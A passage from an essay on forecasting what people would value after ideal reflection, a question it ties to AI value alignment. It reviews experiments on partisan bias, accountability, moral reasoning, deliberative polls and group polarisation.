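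Even for a realist, it matters whether people who were wrong would have been more likely to lose the competition that shaped their beliefs. Competition improves chess players' opinions about openings, because players with bad opinions lose games. Being wrong about traffic would sometimes have made people more likely to lose an election, but it's hard to see how being wrong about whether old streets matter more than low rents would have.

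Debunking arguments are also hard to limit to particular intuitions. Some philosophers, including Peter Singer, have used them against the idea that we owe more to people nearby, while keeping the principle that we should reduce suffering wherever it is. But evolution can explain just as easily why we think pain is bad. If these arguments succeed, the values people now have may be the wrong ones to give an AI system. Michael Dale and Bradford Saad discuss this problem in "Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment" and favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral outlooks share influence over what the system does.

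A forecaster has to predict how people would respond to debunking arguments, but she doesn't have to decide whether those arguments are sound. Anyone with full information would know where her convictions came from, including which she held for her friends' sake and which had helped her career. Carlsmith's Betty would drop a cause if she learned that she had taken it up to impress Beatrice. Ruth might learn something similar about her love of old streets and decide that she loves them anyway.

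## Experiments on individual reasoning

Researchers can change one condition of people's reasoning at a time, such as what they gain by giving a certain answer, whom they have to explain it to, or how long they can think about it. Researchers randomly choose who gets the change, so if the groups then answer very differently, the change is probably the reason. Nobody can take competition out of people's lives to see whether they reason better or worse without it.

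### Paying people to be right

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% to 5.5% between 1980 and 1988. When pollsters asked about it in 1988, over 80% of strong Republicans said it had fallen during Ronald Reagan's presidency, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ask what such answers mean. The Democrats may really have believed unemployment hadn't fallen. They may have known that it had, but not wanted to give Reagan the credit. Or they may not have known, and guessed that things had gone badly under a president they disliked.

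Prior and colleagues asked two national samples of Americans, 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, five questions about the economy. They offered some people a dollar or two for every correct answer. In 2008 they also told a separate group, who were offered no money, that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could. They measured bias as the share of answers that were wrong in a way that suited the person's own party, minus the share that were wrong in the other direction.

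Across both surveys, this bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 with it. The estimated reduction is 5.4 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10. The table shows how partisans answered in 2008.

| | No incentive | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in their own party's favour | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
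| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Wrong in the other direction | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |

The appeal reduced the bias from about 10 points to between 3 and 4, about as much as the money did. But the people who read it gave hardly any more correct answers. They made fewer mistakes that suited their party and more that didn't, perhaps because they suspected themselves of leaning one way and overcorrected. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), also found that people can become less biased without becoming more accurate. Partisans tend to call an opinion a fact if they agree with it. When they could first say whether they agreed, they did this less, but they got no better overall at telling facts from opinions.

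Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half. In a second experiment, they also paid people for admitting they didn't know, and the gap shrank further. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore came from people who knew they were guessing.

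Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) used news headlines in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. In the first, each person judged 16 headlines, half of them true, and some could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. Payment raised the average score only from 10.4 to 11.0, but it reduced partisan bias by 31%, mainly because people accepted more of the true stories that suited the other party (52% instead of 38%). Payment made no clear difference to how often they believed false ones.

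In another of these experiments, some people could earn money both for accuracy and for guessing which headlines their own party's supporters would like. They were worse at telling true stories from false ones than people who could earn money only for accuracy. This supports the distortion hypothesis fairly directly, because both groups had the same reason to be accurate, but one also had a reason to think about what its allies would like.

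Rathje and colleagues also tried a short text instead of money. It told people that most others value accuracy and that sharing false stories can damage a person's reputation. It also told them they would get feedback on their answers. They accepted 44% of the true stories that suited the other party, compared with 35% without the text and 49% with payment. If the remark about reputation helped, the text worked partly by giving people a social reason to be accurate. That would support changing what people gain status for, more than removing concern for status.

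### Sincere belief or a better answer?

Suppose a pollster asks Martin, the councillor who votes for building limits because his voters like them, whether traffic has got worse since a new estate opened, when it has actually eased. Martin may know this and not want to say so, in which case paying him for a correct answer would get him to admit it. But he may have no opinion until he is asked, and then think of a bad jam last week, which suits his side, and stop there. With money at stake, he might think a little longer and remember that he has been getting home earlier.

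In the first case, payment reveals what Martin already believed, and in the second it changes what he believes. John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz, in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, conclude that partisans' answers often don't express sincere, considered beliefs, but that it is hard to tell why. The difference matters to political scientists because Martin may vote based on his thought about the jam if nobody pays him to think further. Both cases are mildly encouraging for predicting ideal reflection, because in each he could give a more accurate answer using only information he already had.

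Sometimes people clearly say things they don't believe. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. Faulty memory can't easily explain this, since people were looking at the photographs when they answered.

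Other partisan beliefs seem sincere. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested whether people who endorsed the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election actually believed it. They encouraged people to be honest, used a method that hides any individual's answer, and let people bet on predictions that followed from the claim. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, and about half of them believed it confidently.

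Economic opinions may also have become harder to shift. After Trump returned to office in 2025, Republicans quickly became more positive about the economy than Democrats. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports an experiment in which Matthew Graham asked over 2,800 adults to forecast economic figures that the government hadn't yet published, so nobody could look them up. The gap between the parties was 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 when people could earn $2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who could earn money spent longer on the questions but wrote down much the same thoughts as those who couldn't. Across 44 American studies that tried payments, appeals and similar methods, the gap shrank by about a quarter on average.

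Partisan disagreement that remains when people are paid for correct answers may be sincere, or the payment may be too small. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes an experiment by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar that found mostly sincere disagreement. Peterson added that people might disagree less about subjects where they have more to lose by being wrong. Two dollars is very little compared with losing a friend or a council seat, although most people answering an anonymous survey risk neither.

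Even if the remaining disagreement is completely sincere, it may have a social origin, as Clare's belief in the building limits did. The election experiments show that people believe the claim about fraud, but not what they would believe if their friends and favourite politicians had never repeated it.

In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman argue that people often use facts as interchangeable justifications for an allegiance. When asserting one fact has a downside, they drop it and keep the allegiance. Martin might accept the true traffic figures for two dollars and then defend the limits by citing noise. If so, we would learn little from his better answers about facts about how his values would change.

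Researchers also have to know the correct answer before they can pay people for giving it. They can look up the unemployment rate, but not how much old streets matter compared with low rents. So these experiments are reasonable evidence that partisan pressure makes some people's factual answers worse, but only indirect evidence about values.

### Explaining yourself to someone

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked students to write down their thoughts on controversial subjects such as capital punishment. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose views they didn't know. Others answered anonymously. Students who knew what their listener thought moved their opinions towards the listener's. Students who didn't know noticed more sides of the question and connected them more than the other groups did.

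The anonymous students, who were under the least social pressure, avoided the conformity of the students with a known listener but thought less carefully than the students who had to face a stranger. Removing social pressure was therefore not enough to produce the best reasoning. These results give some support to the distortion hypothesis when the listener is known and to the discipline hypothesis when the listener is a stranger.

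Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that having to explain yourself leads to more self-critical thinking only under rather special conditions. You have to know before you form an opinion that you will need to explain it. Your listener has to be well informed, have a good reason to ask, and hold views you don't know. She also has to want accuracy, and care more about how you reached your answer than about what the answer was. Members of a town council rarely have a listener like this.

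Timing matters because people tend to defend positions they have already taken. In 1989, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that students who had stated their opinions before writing down their thoughts responded to accountability by looking for more support for those opinions. The councillor has been making speeches for twenty years, and she might use a conversation with a fair-minded stranger to improve her case for the building limit. Anyone who hopes that people will reflect well once they stop competing has to allow for the positions they took while competing.

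More effort doesn't always give a better answer either. In another experiment from 1989, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's marks. Everyone learned how many hours the student studied, which is useful, and some also got personal details that didn't help. People given these details paid less attention to the hours. Those who expected to justify their predictions made this mistake more, apparently because they tried to take everything into account.

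Accountability helped in a case where people knew, or could easily see, that their anger was irrelevant to the judgement they were making. Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) made some people angry with a film clip and then asked them about unrelated accidents. Anger made people want harsher punishments for those responsible for the accidents, but it had much less influence on participants who expected to explain their judgements to an expert.

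Most of these experiments are decades old and used fairly small groups of American students, so the size of the effects is unclear. If the effects are real, Christiano's plan to decouple deliberation from competition should give people a demanding audience instead of leaving them alone. Such an audience needn't control anyone's money or career. But the students presumably made an effort because they cared what a stranger would think of them. Carlsmith expects his ghost to lose interest in status, and a ghost who didn't care what anyone thought might have no reason to prepare for an audience's questions.

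### Two minutes to think

Idealised conditions nearly always include more time to think. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, describes the social intuitionist model, on which moral judgements come from quick emotional responses, not from reasoning. If the model is right, more time might only give people better justifications for the same moral judgements.

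In the first experiment of *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had some people solve trick problems before considering moral dilemmas. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. The researchers hoped that noticing such traps would make people more reflective. People who reflected more on the problems gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater benefit to others.

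Their second experiment was about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister. People read either a strong or a weak argument that this was morally acceptable, then judged whether it was, either immediately or after two minutes. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had the two minutes. This looked like good evidence that people respond better to arguments when they have time to think.

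Neither result has held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications in which Czech students read the same story with the same arguments and delays. Preregistered means the researchers published their plans before collecting data, so they couldn't choose an analysis afterwards to suit the result. Among the first 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the delay made a difference. Among the next 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, and the two-minute delay didn't increase it. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two more failures and describes one, in which people who saw the trick problems first did not give more utilitarian answers.

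More recent work describes the effects of reflection differently. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people pay more attention to moral rules, but not to consequences. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for a very fast answer to each dilemma and then let them reconsider. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time.

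The evidence no longer supports predicting that people would become steadily more utilitarian as they reflected, as the 2012 experiments might have suggested. It doesn't support the opposite prediction either. But it also doesn't show that more time to reflect has no effect. The Czech students had two minutes for a question about which most people have strong feelings, and nobody could answer their objections or tell them anything new. People do sometimes change their minds about sexual morality, but they tend to need more time.

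### Do philosophers reason better?

Professional philosophers have spent many years thinking about moral questions and have read most of the well-known arguments. If training and practice make people's moral judgements more reliable, philosophers should be less swayed than other people by things that don't matter, such as the order in which they read two cases.

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people consider moral cases affects their judgments, using over 300 philosophers, over 700 other academics and over 1,300 non-academics. People tend to judge diverting a runaway trolley more harshly if they have first considered pushing a man in front of it. The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles they accepted at the end, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good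 result than as a side effect.

Philosophers could object that they had answered more quickly than they would in their own work. So in 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They also used a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another would have a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise save nobody. Most people prefer the certain option when they read that 200 people will be saved, but prefer the gamble when they read that 400 will die, although the outcomes are the same. The philosophers were no more consistent than other academics. The delay didn't help, and neither did being an expert on these questions or having had a stable opinion beforehand.

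Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) compared ethicists with ordinary people on five well-known biases. The ethicists still showed some of the biases, but in some cases they did slightly better than ordinary people. Expertise may therefore help a little, but not nearly enough to make experts immune.

These results give some reason to doubt that full information would settle where reflection ends. The philosophers' principles depended partly on the order of cases they had read a few minutes earlier, which is a small, real example of the path dependence that Freivogel and others found in simulations. We don't know how long the effect lasted. A philosopher with full information would know about the effect and could reread the cases in the other order to try to correct her judgement, but if she then reached a different answer, she would still have to decide which of the two to correct.

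The experiments also show that some mistakes aren't caused by competition and would remain without it. Nobody gained status or allies by judging the trolley cases in one order or the other, and people could answer without their colleagues finding out.

### What students bought for lunch

People may change their opinions without acting differently. When Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, a share that wasn't clearly lower than that of the other professors.

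In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They randomly assigned students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

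The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterward, this fell to 45% for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% for the rest. In a 2021 follow-up, the same researchers found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, while a comparison group again stayed the same.

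Schwitzgebel had expected the class to have no effect, because ethics seemed to make little difference to ethicists. The result is good evidence that a short encounter with moral arguments can change what some people do, but it isn't clear that the arguments were responsible. The video shown in the class probably wasn't the main cause, since only half of the students in the follow-up saw a video of factory farms, and the other half changed their opinions just as much. But the students may have learned that people they respected disapproved of factory farming. If the class worked by changing the social consequences of eating meat, we couldn't conclude that the students would keep the new view without those consequences.

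The change may also last. The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave about 100 students a 50-minute talk on how meat affects the climate and people's health. Three years later, they were still buying less meat than a similar group who had heard a different talk. However, these may be unusually successful cases. Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur (2025) combined the results of 41 randomised studies of efforts to get people to eat less meat and other animal products, and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations. This means the average participant would eat less meat than about 53% of people outside the programme, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

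The classes gave students information and arguments, but none of them reduced the social pressure on the students, who still had the same friends and the same restaurants. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether reasons can influence people under ordinary social pressure than of what would happen without it. Calling the change an improvement also assumes that eating less meat is better, which is one of the questions people would be reflecting on.

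### What a short experiment can miss

These experiments changed people's conditions only briefly and mildly. Prior and colleagues gave people about a minute for each question, the Czech students had two minutes to think, and the philosophy students had one 50-minute discussion. None of the experiments made participants secure for life or removed their need for friends. The participants had all grown up competing for status and allies, and they knew they would return to that competition afterward. A student who began to doubt her friends' politics would still have dinner with them that evening, so she had a reason not to take the doubt too far.

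We should therefore be careful about results that show no effect, since two years of thinking might make a difference even if two minutes do not. Most of the experiments tried only one or two amounts of time or money. Researchers could learn more by comparing several, such as payments of $2, $20 and $200, or an afternoon, a week and a month to think about the same moral question. If the effect kept growing, there would be some reason to expect more change beyond the range tested. If it levelled off early, increasing the amount further would probably not help.

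The positive results can only show effects that happen quickly. Someone who gives answers to please her party can stop within seconds when she is paid for being right. She may have learned to check facts and listen to objections because rivals would catch her mistakes, but she won't lose those habits as quickly. If Dai is right that such habits decay without competition, the decay could take decades. A short experiment would then detect the benefit of removing pressure but miss the harm. It would also miss equally slow benefits, such as Clare gradually giving up a conviction that nobody rewards any more.

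## Observed group deliberation

A deliberative poll brings people closer to ideal conditions than giving them two minutes to think or two dollars for a correct answer. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has organised these polls since the 1990s. A few hundred people spend a weekend discussing public questions with people who disagree with them, using balanced information and helped by trained moderators. Little depends on what they conclude, and they give their final answers in private. Fishkin told Salon (2025) that he had used the method in 160 cases around the world. He wants to know what the public would think under good conditions, which is a modest version of the question about ideal reflection. Unlike ideal reflection, these conditions can be created and the results observed.

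### A weekend in Dallas

A deliberative poll has five steps:

1. The organisers write a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal, and a committee of people with opposing views checks it for balance and accuracy.
2. A polling organisation recruits a random sample of the public and asks for their opinions before they have read anything.
3. The organisers divide the participants at random into small groups. Moderators, who hide their own views, try to cover the arguments on both sides, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
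4. Experts who disagree with each other answer these questions in front of everyone.
5. The participants fill in the original questionnaire again.

A control group answers the questionnaire twice without the briefing or the discussions. The small groups never vote on the proposals, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States came to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. Another 844 people formed the control group. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the discussions.

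The researchers were most interested in 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its most extreme members. The table gives the average ratings for five of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats before and after | Republicans before and after |
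|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they can apply to return | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.9, 5.3 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.2, 8.6 | 4.2, 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3, 6.3 | 3.3, 2.6 |
| Give every newborn child a government bond | 6.8, 3.5 | 2.7, 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 |

Republican support for sending undocumented immigrants home fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for the bond, a central promise of one Democratic presidential candidate, fell from 62% to 21%. The control group hardly changed. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, though not on the Green New Deal. They also felt warmer towards each other. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35.

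Some of these results are less impressive than they sound. People who had answered 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals. They couldn't have become more extreme, but they did move more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less. Fishkin and colleagues had expected the biggest effect on the most divisive issues, because they think partisans have rarely taken the other side's arguments on those issues seriously. That would fit the hypothesis that competition distorts reasoning, but a wide gap also has more room to shrink.

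Fishkin's group has repeated the exercise on other subjects. In Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, he describes a 2023 poll on elections, in which Republicans became much more supportive of voting rights for felons and Democrats accepted ballot audits that Republicans had first wanted. An entry on Participedia, an online record of such projects, describes a poll of first-time voters in July 2024. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed that state's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. People have had less time to adopt party positions on such algorithms than on immigration, so if they change their minds as much, the temporary loss of partisan pressure becomes a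 less likely explanation for the changes in Dallas.

### Why they changed their minds

Many Republicans in Dallas had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes. Colorado Politics (2026), drawing on a book by Fishkin, reports that they learned otherwise during the discussions. If this is why they changed their minds, they corrected a factual mistake like Alfred's about his puppy, and their values may not have changed.

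But facts alone don't seem to be enough. In earlier polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. In Dallas, participants also heard from others who had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Talking with someone whose cousin might be deported probably brings the facts to mind more vividly than a briefing does, which is what Brandt wanted. The conversation also makes it more awkward to keep supporting deportation. Participants answered in private, which should have reduced this pressure, but some may have come to believe what was comfortable to say.

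Like the students who thought most carefully in Tetlock's experiments, the participants had to discuss their reasons with strangers whose views they didn't know. However, they had already formed opinions on most of the questions, which tends to make people defend the views they hold. We can't tell from the poll how much the moderators, the experts or the mixture of people affected the results.

### Ten months later

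Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the same people through the 2020 election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, participants had moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. By July 2020 they had moved much of the way back, and the researchers found no clear lasting effect on their policy opinions compared with the control group.

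The participants' votes are harder to explain. Shortly before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and by 28.2 among the participants. Fishkin and colleagues don't think the gap arose because different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, and both groups judged the government's response to the pandemic similarly once the researchers allowed for their politics. The researchers suggest that the weekend led to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress, and thought their own opinions more worth hearing. The difference in votes was largest among people whose policy opinions were initially slightly left of centre, including some Republicans, so perhaps they had become better at choosing the candidate they agreed with. This explanation is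 plausible, but the researchers had to make strong assumptions to work out which of these changes affected the votes.

There are at least three possible reasons the policy opinions faded. The participants may have forgotten the arguments. They may have gone home to friends and news programmes that rewarded their old opinions, as Clare's allies rewarded hers. Or they may have been responding in Dallas to the people around them, and gone back to what they really thought once those people had left. The opinions from the weekend are the better guide to what people would think without competition if the second explanation is right, but the old opinions are the better guide if the third is right.

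The researchers think a mixture of forgetting and home life best explains the fading. They also point out that the fading matters little for a public consultation, which needs opinions only while the arguments are fresh. It matters more for predicting what people would value after ideal reflection. We could help test the two explanations by reminding some participants of the arguments after ten months and letting others keep meeting people who disagree with them. If the reminder restored the opinions from the weekend, forgetting would be the likely explanation.

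### Like-minded groups

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people, liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. This is group polarisation, the tendency of people to move further in the direction they already leaned after discussing something as a group.

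Sunstein gives two main reasons why like-minded groups become more extreme when they deliberate. People compare themselves with the rest of the group and don't want to seem less committed. They also hear a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose that six supporters of a carbon tax each know two arguments for it and one against. If the arguments for it are all different but the one against is the same, then after an hour's talk each of them knows twelve arguments for the tax and one against. They may respond sensibly to these arguments and still be badly misled. More time with the same people wouldn't help much, which is a problem for a councillor who would sincerely prefer to reflect only with her allies.

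The Colorado groups had no opponents in the room, no balanced briefing and no panel of experts, and they tried to reach a joint answer. Any of these could explain why the results differ from those in Dallas, but the two studies alone can't show which mattered most because all of them changed together. Whether people answered privately can't be the whole explanation, because *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that people's anonymous opinions also became more extreme and more alike.

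Other experiments help separate the causes of polarisation. In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) put people with similar opinions about immigration in the same groups, but gave them information, a moderator and rules for the discussion. These groups didn't become more extreme. Grönlund, Kim Strandberg and Staffan Himmelroos (2019) then compared like-minded groups with and without such rules, and found polarisation only in the groups without them. So a well-run discussion may partly make up for the lack of disagreement. Sunstein (2000) had already accepted that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise, and attributed this to their setting.

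A moderate opinion isn't better just because it's moderate, so these results don't show whether people in Dallas or Colorado moved closer to their ideal opinions. Some of the Boulder liberals may have ended up closer to what they would think after a thousand years of reflection, and some of the Dallas Republicans further away. A better reason to distrust the discussions in Colorado is that people heard mostly one side. We can judge the procedure on that basis without knowing where anyone would end up.

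### Who gets heard

Deliberation could also go wrong because some participants have higher status than others. In 2012 Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker published an experiment in which 94 groups of five people had to choose a principle for distributing income. The researchers varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimous vote. In most of the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. Women came closest to equality when they were a large majority and the group decided by majority vote. When there were only one or two women, they did better if the decision had to be unanimous, presumably because the others couldn't outvote them.

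Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, studied opinions instead of speaking time. Their concept of a "full-consideration" attitude, the one a person would have with unlimited information and unlimited reflection, is very close to ideal reflection. Nobody can observe this attitude, so they looked for signs that discussion was pulling people away from it. If participants mainly wanted approval, opinions within a group should usually have become more alike, more extreme and closer to the initial opinions of its socially advantaged members (men, and people with more education or income). If participants weighed the arguments, each of these changes should have been about as common as its opposite.

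The researchers examined 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants. They counted each small group once for every issue it discussed, which gave them 2,601 cases.

| Change in the group | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Opinions became more alike | 59.5% |
| Average opinion became more extreme | 45.4% |
| Average opinion moved towards the advantaged members | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage |

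These effects were also small on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical group moved 0.022 towards the middle, slightly less than if five of twenty members had each moved by a tenth of the scale. Individual opinions changed much more, by 0.2 on average. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged usually moved slightly further.

This is good evidence that advantaged members don't routinely win people over in deliberative polls. It is weaker evidence that participants moved towards their full-consideration attitudes. For example, if the briefing or the experts favoured one side, most groups might shift the same way without becoming more alike, more extreme or closer to their richer members' views. Luskin and colleagues also define a full-consideration attitude as the one that best fits a person's values and interests. Many subjectivists would like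 to accept that definition, but the difficulties Carlsmith raised were about which values those are.

The two studies don't contradict each other either. Women may well have spoken less than men in the deliberative polls without adopting men's opinions. Fishkin's participants didn't have to reach a decision together, so they had less reason to give way. But if the quieter members never voiced arguments that only they knew, those arguments couldn't influence anyone else, and comparing opinions before and after wouldn't reveal that they were missing.

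### Agreeing on what the question is

People who still disagree after a discussion may now agree about what they disagree on. Suppose Ruth, Martin and Clare can choose a strict building limit, a mild one or none at all. Clare prefers no limit, but she thinks a mild one would be the worst option because it would bring all the paperwork of a strict limit and save hardly any old streets.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
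|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Mild | None | Strict |
| Martin | Strict | Mild | None |
| Clare | None | Strict | Mild |

Martin and Clare prefer strict to mild, Ruth and Martin prefer mild to none, and Ruth and Clare prefer none to strict. Whatever the council chooses, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative, so there is no answer to what the council as a whole wants.

Now suppose they talk, and Clare comes to think, like the others, that the question is how much building to allow. She still wants no limit, but now prefers a mild limit to a strict one. The mild limit then beats each alternative by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their first choice. Preferences like these are single-peaked, which means that we can put the options in one order such that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction.

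Christian List, Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) measured the largest share of participants in deliberative polls whose preferences fit a single order. In the example, this share rises from two-thirds to all. They found that the share in the polls tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that hadn't attracted much public attention and among people who had learned more.

This gives a forecaster an easier target. She might be able to predict that reflection would leave people comparing the options on one scale, and roughly where the middle would be, without predicting that they would agree. But the organisers may have supplied the scale. If they describe the options in the briefing as more or less building, participants will probably think of them that way, whereas they might have asked instead who gets to live in the town.

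### Should people compete instead?

The political scientist Ian Shapiro thinks deliberation is the wrong goal for politics. In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (2017), he compares politicians who seek agreement to firms that fix prices instead of competing. He would rather have two strong parties, one governing and the other attacking its record and hoping to replace it. This competition makes each party defend a programme it would really carry out, and voters know whom to blame.

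Shapiro also thinks people can easily abuse rules meant to make them deliberate. A jury that must be unanimous may talk until everyone understands the evidence, or it may give in to one stubborn, unreasonable juror when everyone else wants to go home. The unanimity rule that gives this juror power is the same one that gave a lone woman a better hearing in the experiment on gender. In legislatures, the people who gain from such rules tend to have intense preferences and plenty of money. In 2009, for example, several Republican senators were interested in a climate bill until activists threatened to run candidates against them.

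If deliberative polls had real power, people would have a reason to capture them. They avoid this because they don't decide anything, but Shapiro asks why anybody should then pay attention to them. He thinks that the British House of Lords deliberated best after it lost most of its powers in 1911, and became more partisan after reforms in 1999 gave it more legitimacy.

Fishkin and colleagues accept much of the criticism of how voters behave now, but think voters may have poor opportunities rather than poor abilities. A deliberative poll doesn't require participants to agree, so a crank can't block it by refusing to. It needn't weaken elections either. If participants follow the campaign more closely afterwards, the parties should have to compete harder for their votes. Stanford CDDRL's *NextGen Roundtable* describes a programme for the 2026 midterm elections that asked participants to deliberate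 rather than debate. Shapiro would prefer debate, but people could do one and then the other.

This seems a good answer to the charge that polls weaken competition, but not to the problem of power. If a poll were to settle immigration law, lobbyists would try to get their friends onto the committee that checks the briefing. The same problem would be enormous for the long reflection that MacAskill and Ord describe, because its conclusions might determine what people do with everything they have. Christiano's plan would reduce the temptation, because Alice couldn't take Bob's share by controlling a meeting. She could still try to persuade him, though.

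### From a weekend to a long reflection

The people who came to Dallas had agreed to give up a weekend to talk about politics. Luskin and colleagues note that socially marginal people and those who know and care little about a topic are especially likely to stay away from such events. This makes it hard to apply the results to everyone. The people Dai worries about, who don't want to re-examine their morality, may also be the least likely to accept an invitation.

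A weekend poll also can't show whether people would keep changing their minds, or whether the two parties would stay as close after years of reflection. Comparing the small groups within a poll could tell us a little more. The organisers in Dallas assigned people at random to around 40 groups, so the groups should have started with roughly similar opinions. If the groups' final opinions differed by more than chance would explain, those opinions depended partly on whom people had talked to and in what order. A poll that lasted several months could show whether these differences grew.

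Finally, someone has to decide what counts as good conditions for deliberation. In Dallas, the organisers chose proposals that politicians and policymakers were already discussing, and a committee judged whether the arguments were balanced. The organisers also treated everyone's opinion as equally worth hearing and encouraged civility. Most readers will probably approve of these choices, but someone who thinks that moral questions belong to religious elders would not. People who disagree about good conditions could design rival versions of the same poll, with participants assigned to them at random. The choice of version would matter less if they all led to the same opinions; otherwise, a forecaster would have to say whose idea of good conditions she was using.

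## The historical record of moral change

The historical record covers centuries of moral change, far longer than the weekend a deliberative poll lasts. In "The Moral Problem" (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, and inferred that fully rational people would eventually agree about the questions that still divide us. His inference depends on why people came to agree. If good reasoning changed their minds, better conditions for reasoning should move them further in the same direction, but idealised conditions might remove the cause if it was war, wealth or fear.

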